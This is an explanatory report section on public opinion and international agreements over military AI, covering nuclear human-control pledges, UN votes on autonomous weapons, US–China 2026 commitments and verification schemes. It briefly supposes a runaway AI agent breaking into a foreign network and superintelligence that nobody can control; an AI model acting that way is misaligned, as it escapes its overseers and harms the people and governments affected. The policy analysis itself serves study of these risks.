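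The influence of public opinion is easier to judge when the public and officials disagree. The public leaned against AI that selects targets, but the Pentagon expanded its use. More Americans favored letting AI companies limit military uses than forcing them to give full access, but Trump ordered agencies to stop companies from imposing such limits. These are only two cases, and in both the executive branch could act without a vote in Congress.

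Public pressure does not explain the hurry either. Polls in June and October found only limited enthusiasm for leading the world in AI or competing with China, and Hegseth had issued his strategy months earlier.

This fits the findings of Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page's *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), which compared decades of surveys of officials, business leaders, experts and the public. Internationally minded business leaders had the most influence on officials, followed by experts, while the public usually had much less. AI companies don't fit this pattern neatly because they were divided in 2026, when most accepted the Pentagon's terms and the one that refused lost its place.

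Leaders can also influence voters. Voters split by party over the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth, although they agreed across parties about human control over lethal force. Many people had probably just learned about the dispute and adopted the views of politicians they trusted. A senator who cites a poll to support a position may be citing an opinion that party leaders helped create.

Polls could also miss some of public opinion's effect on policy. Key wrote about "latent" opinion, meaning views that voters don't yet hold strongly but might if something went wrong. A senator might support a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons because having opposed it would look terrible after an accident. Voters would then be influencing policy before most of them had thought about it, and AI's low rank among their top issues would understate their influence.

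To find such an effect, researchers could check whether senators from states with more worried voters were more likely than others in their party to support limits. They could also look for drafts that changed after a poll or an accident, or interview the staff who wrote them. The launch ban would be a poor test because too few people oppose it. Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting would be a better test because it would restrict something the armed forces may want to do.

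## How these views shape international agreements

No treaty specifically limits military AI. Governments have agreed on several statements of principle that reflect much the same fears as the surveys: a machine that launches nuclear weapons, a faulty system that starts a war, or AI that nobody can control. The strongest military powers have mostly accepted promises that require little of them and resisted the rest.

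### Human control over nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government published this statement in its own account of the meeting, but the two leaders did not sign a treaty.

Biden and Xi's promise is narrower than existing American policy because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon committed to keeping a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, and "informing" seems to cover the warnings a president receives.

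A year later, the UN General Assembly, in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded human control over entire nuclear command and control systems. It listed malfunctions, hacking, automation bias and shorter decision times among the possible causes of an accidental nuclear launch. American practitioners and Chinese defense scholars have named most of the same dangers. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they keep people in control.

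The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Despite these votes, the nine governments may oppose letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The resolution approvingly quotes the Biden–Xi statement and a similar British and French policy, yet none of those four countries supported the resolution. They may have objected to its wider scope, to publishing details of their command systems, or to its repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the resolution's limited effect to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

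### Declarations on responsible use

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. It mainly addresses the fear of unreliable or badly supervised systems. Countries that endorse it promise to test military AI, train people to resist automation bias, and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the November 2023 revision left this out. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

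The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. Support for their declarations has fallen.

| Summit | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries backed a general call to action | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries backed a more detailed "blueprint for action" | Signed | Declined |
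| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries signed a list of 20 principles | Declined | Declined |

The A Coruña principles, which were not legally binding, included human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Reuters reported that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign, so the low number of signatories may be due more to diplomacy than to views on AI. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead.

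The American position has also changed at the UN. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The later resolution asked countries to work on the risks and meet for three days of talks. The American delegation objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI.

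Klare connects this vote to President Trump's talk of winning an AI race. That is plausible, since the main change in a year was the administration. But the same administration opposed UN resolutions on many subjects. According to the United Nations, only Israel and Ukraine joined the United States in voting against a resolution on building confidence in outer space. The American vote on AI may therefore reflect a dislike of UN processes as much as a fear of falling behind.

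UN members met in Geneva for three days in June 2026 to discuss military AI, without the United States. Many participants warned that faster decisions and AI errors make unintended escalation more likely (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). They considered measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary exchange of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants mostly agreed only that the talks should continue.

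### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The UN's resolutions on autonomous weapons come closest to describing the whole chain from competition to disaster. The 2025 resolution expressed concern about "an emerging arms race", miscalculation, escalation, and armed groups acquiring the weapons (quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The General Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*). In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, up from 156 in that committee a year earlier (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

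A large majority can leave out the countries that matter most. China, India, Israel and Turkey, which have been developing such weapons, abstained on the 2024 resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024). So did Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had particular reason to worry about limits that Russia, which voted against the resolution, might ignore.

Negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block any agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners had accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

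At a conference in Geneva that November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the proposal failed. After overnight talks, the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

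Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained in Deen's (2026) *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that countries had avoided the word "negotiate" and had dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. The wording left open whether the result would be a treaty, a set of guidelines or nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the agreement a "significant achievement".

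Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as supporters of a ban on cluster bombs did through the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Rauf thinks this depends on whether the next two years of CCW talks produce anything. A separate treaty would avoid the Russian veto, but Russia wouldn't have to join.

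The cluster bomb treaty is a discouraging precedent for agreements on military AI. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster bombs in their war. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared Russia. Supporters can reply that more than 100 countries still belong to it, and that a treaty can make a weapon less acceptable even to countries that never sign.

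### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. The September agreements are in writing, while the best-known result of the November meeting comes from what an American official said on television.

*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists commitments to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Separately, the two countries' armed forces would complete a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

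An incident channel is a response to the fear that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. Chinese officials might use it to explain that a runaway AI agent, not their government, had broken into an American computer network. But Xinhua's text doesn't define an "AI incident" or specify who would answer a call. It also lists the military memorandum separately, so the AI channel might not cover weapons.

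After the Shenzhen talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

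| Meeting | Commitment | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written list of outcomes |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Written list of outcomes |
| September | A future memorandum on military crisis communication | Written list of outcomes |
| November | Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Unspecified "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks |
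| November | People involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's interview |

The quotations from Trump and from China's account appear in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's phrase is about AI in general, so it doesn't confirm Bessent's claim about military decisions.

Bessent also described the agreement in two very different ways, according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for advanced AI, and then that SI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions".

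If the agreement covers every military decision, both countries would have to give up drones that choose their own targets, and neither has announced that it will. If it covers only major actions, it would leave out the most likely way for an accidental war to begin, as in the earlier example of the two drone swarms, where no single shot was a major military action.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He mainly feared frontier AI rather than weapons, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

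Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants to use the presidency to reach a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The United States, China, Russia and India all belong to the G20, so an agreement there would include countries that could ignore a treaty written only by its supporters. The agreement could also address the danger of superintelligence, which the talks on autonomous weapons don't cover.

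But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. Independent checks would require access to laboratories that are mostly in the United States and China, and the US government objected to much milder proposals at the UN. Britain is also asking others to accept principles that it hasn't yet written into its own law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

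### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites could find missile silos and bomber bases, and inspectors could visit up to 18 times a year to check how many warheads a missile carried. The treaty expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, but for most of the time it was in force, each country had a good idea of what the other had deployed.

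Inspectors have much less to count with AI. A drone that waits for an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. An inspector who found 500 drones with the approval step switched on would not know whether it would still be on the next day.

The overlap between military and civilian uses of AI also complicates international agreements. Limits on powerful AI models, unlike a ban on missiles, would affect hospitals and banks. And a government could obey a limit on military models but adapt a commercial one when it needed to, as the Chinese army's interest in DeepSeek suggests.

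Inspection can endanger the country that allows it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating but not so much that it exposes a country to attack. This balance is especially difficult to achieve with software. If a country let a rival's experts read the code that guides its air defenses, they could check that the code complied with the agreement, but they might also learn how to fool it.

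Each government also doubts the other's motives. American officials may suspect that China wants limits because it is behind, while Chinese officials may suspect that the United States wants limits to keep its lead. Trump's June memorandum gives Chinese officials some reason to suspect this.

### Limits on uses

Governments can avoid the problem of counting AI systems by limiting what people do with them. For example, the United States and China can keep people in charge of nuclear launches, as the Biden–Xi statement calls for, without revealing their best models or slowing their research.

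One objection to a promise to require human approval for nuclear launches and drone strikes is that nobody can see whether a country is keeping it. This is a much bigger problem for drones, because an army under pressure could gain a lot by letting them strike without approval. Few leaders would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, whatever their rivals did.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to partly verify compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons. For each attack, a weapon would record what its operator saw and decided. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a short code computed from it. If someone later accused the army of letting a machine choose the target, the army could show investigators the record. They could then check it against the code, which would no longer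 match if the record had been changed.

This would help settle disputes about attacks an army had recorded, but an army could leave an attack out of the system and deny responsibility. An army could also record an officer approving each strike after a one-second glance, and the code would prove only that the record was genuine, not that the officer had considered the strike.

### Incident hotlines

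Hotlines require much less trust, because neither country has to give up a weapon. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled. A hotline couldn't stop a one-minute battle between drones, but it could help in the hours afterward, while leaders decide whether the other side meant to attack.

A crisis hotline is useful only if both governments are willing to use it. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Some American analysts think Chinese leaders see crisis communication as a safety net that would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast.

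If "our software malfunctioned" became an accepted excuse, a government could also attack deliberately and blame its AI. The other side would have more reason to believe the explanation if that government grounded the drones involved or handed over their records. Offering the explanation without doing either might make the other side more suspicious.

### Inspecting computing hardware

Frontier AI resembles a missile program in that companies train the largest models with thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Several proposals, including the treaty against superintelligence described in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore rely on tracking hardware.

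Yonadav Shavit set out how inspectors might check a training run in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the model it was training, and the company would record the data and methods it used. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips, repeat small parts of the training from the company's record, and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. They would also track who owned large numbers of chips, so that nobody could train a forbidden model on hardware unknown to inspectors.

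Such a system could support a limit on the size of training runs, but it would do little about weapons, which can run on far less hardware. The drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, for example, carried a single small computer. Even for frontier AI, better algorithms could let a company train a dangerous model with fewer chips than the limit allowed, and some smuggled chips might go undetected. Governments would also have to let inspectors into data centers that handle commercial and perhaps military secrets.

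Imperfect inspections can still be useful. In the earlier example with invented numbers, North would hold back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that South would too. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching South early enough for North to catch up, so that North ends up with 2, the value of both countries building, instead of 0. If *p* is the probability that South holds back, holding back is now worth 4*p* + 1.6(1 − *p*) to North. Building is worth *p* + 2, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above about 29%.

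If a surprise would be devastating, with a value of −4, the same inspections lower the required confidence only from 86% to 55%. In both cases, the difficult part is detecting a violation early enough. Building a missile force takes years, which gives a rival time to respond, but switching an army's drones to full autonomy could take an afternoon. A large training run can take months, so it falls between the two.

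### Whether shared fear is enough

People who think arms control for AI is possible point out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements even though they didn't trust each other. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and within a year they had agreed to set up a hotline and to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. On this view, American and Chinese leaders don't need to trust each other to see that an accidental war would be a disaster for both countries.

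There is enough political support to attempt an agreement. Most practitioners in IST's survey wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and people in several countries preferred international rules on military AI to national ones. Those who think an agreement could work can also point to the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which countries adopted before any army had widely used the weapons. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban.

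Skeptics think the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a better comparison. Biology, like AI, has many peaceful uses, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. The treaty had no inspection system. The United States had already given up its biological weapons program, but the Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its own program into the largest in history. If AI is similar, countries that secretly broke an agreement would gain an advantage over those that kept it.

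President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons program in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because he thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Soviet cheating on the treaty was a serious danger, but it didn't leave the United States defenseless. Similarly, a country that kept people in charge of its nuclear weapons would lose little if a rival secretly automated its own, and the rival would take on most of the extra risk of an accident.

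Autonomous drones are harder to restrict than blinding lasers. Armies could easily give up the lasers because they had other ways to do the same job, but an army whose drones need an operator's approval to attack could lose a battle to one whose drones don't, particularly if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine would be taking a large risk if it accepted a limit and relied on Russia's promise to do the same.

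Whether an agreement not to build superintelligence would hold depends on what governments expect to happen if someone cheats. If leaders in both Washington and Beijing believed that nobody could control such a system, they would see secretly building one as a way to destroy their own country, and even weak inspections might be enough. But if either government expected to keep control, it would see the agreement as a chance to win while the other country waited.
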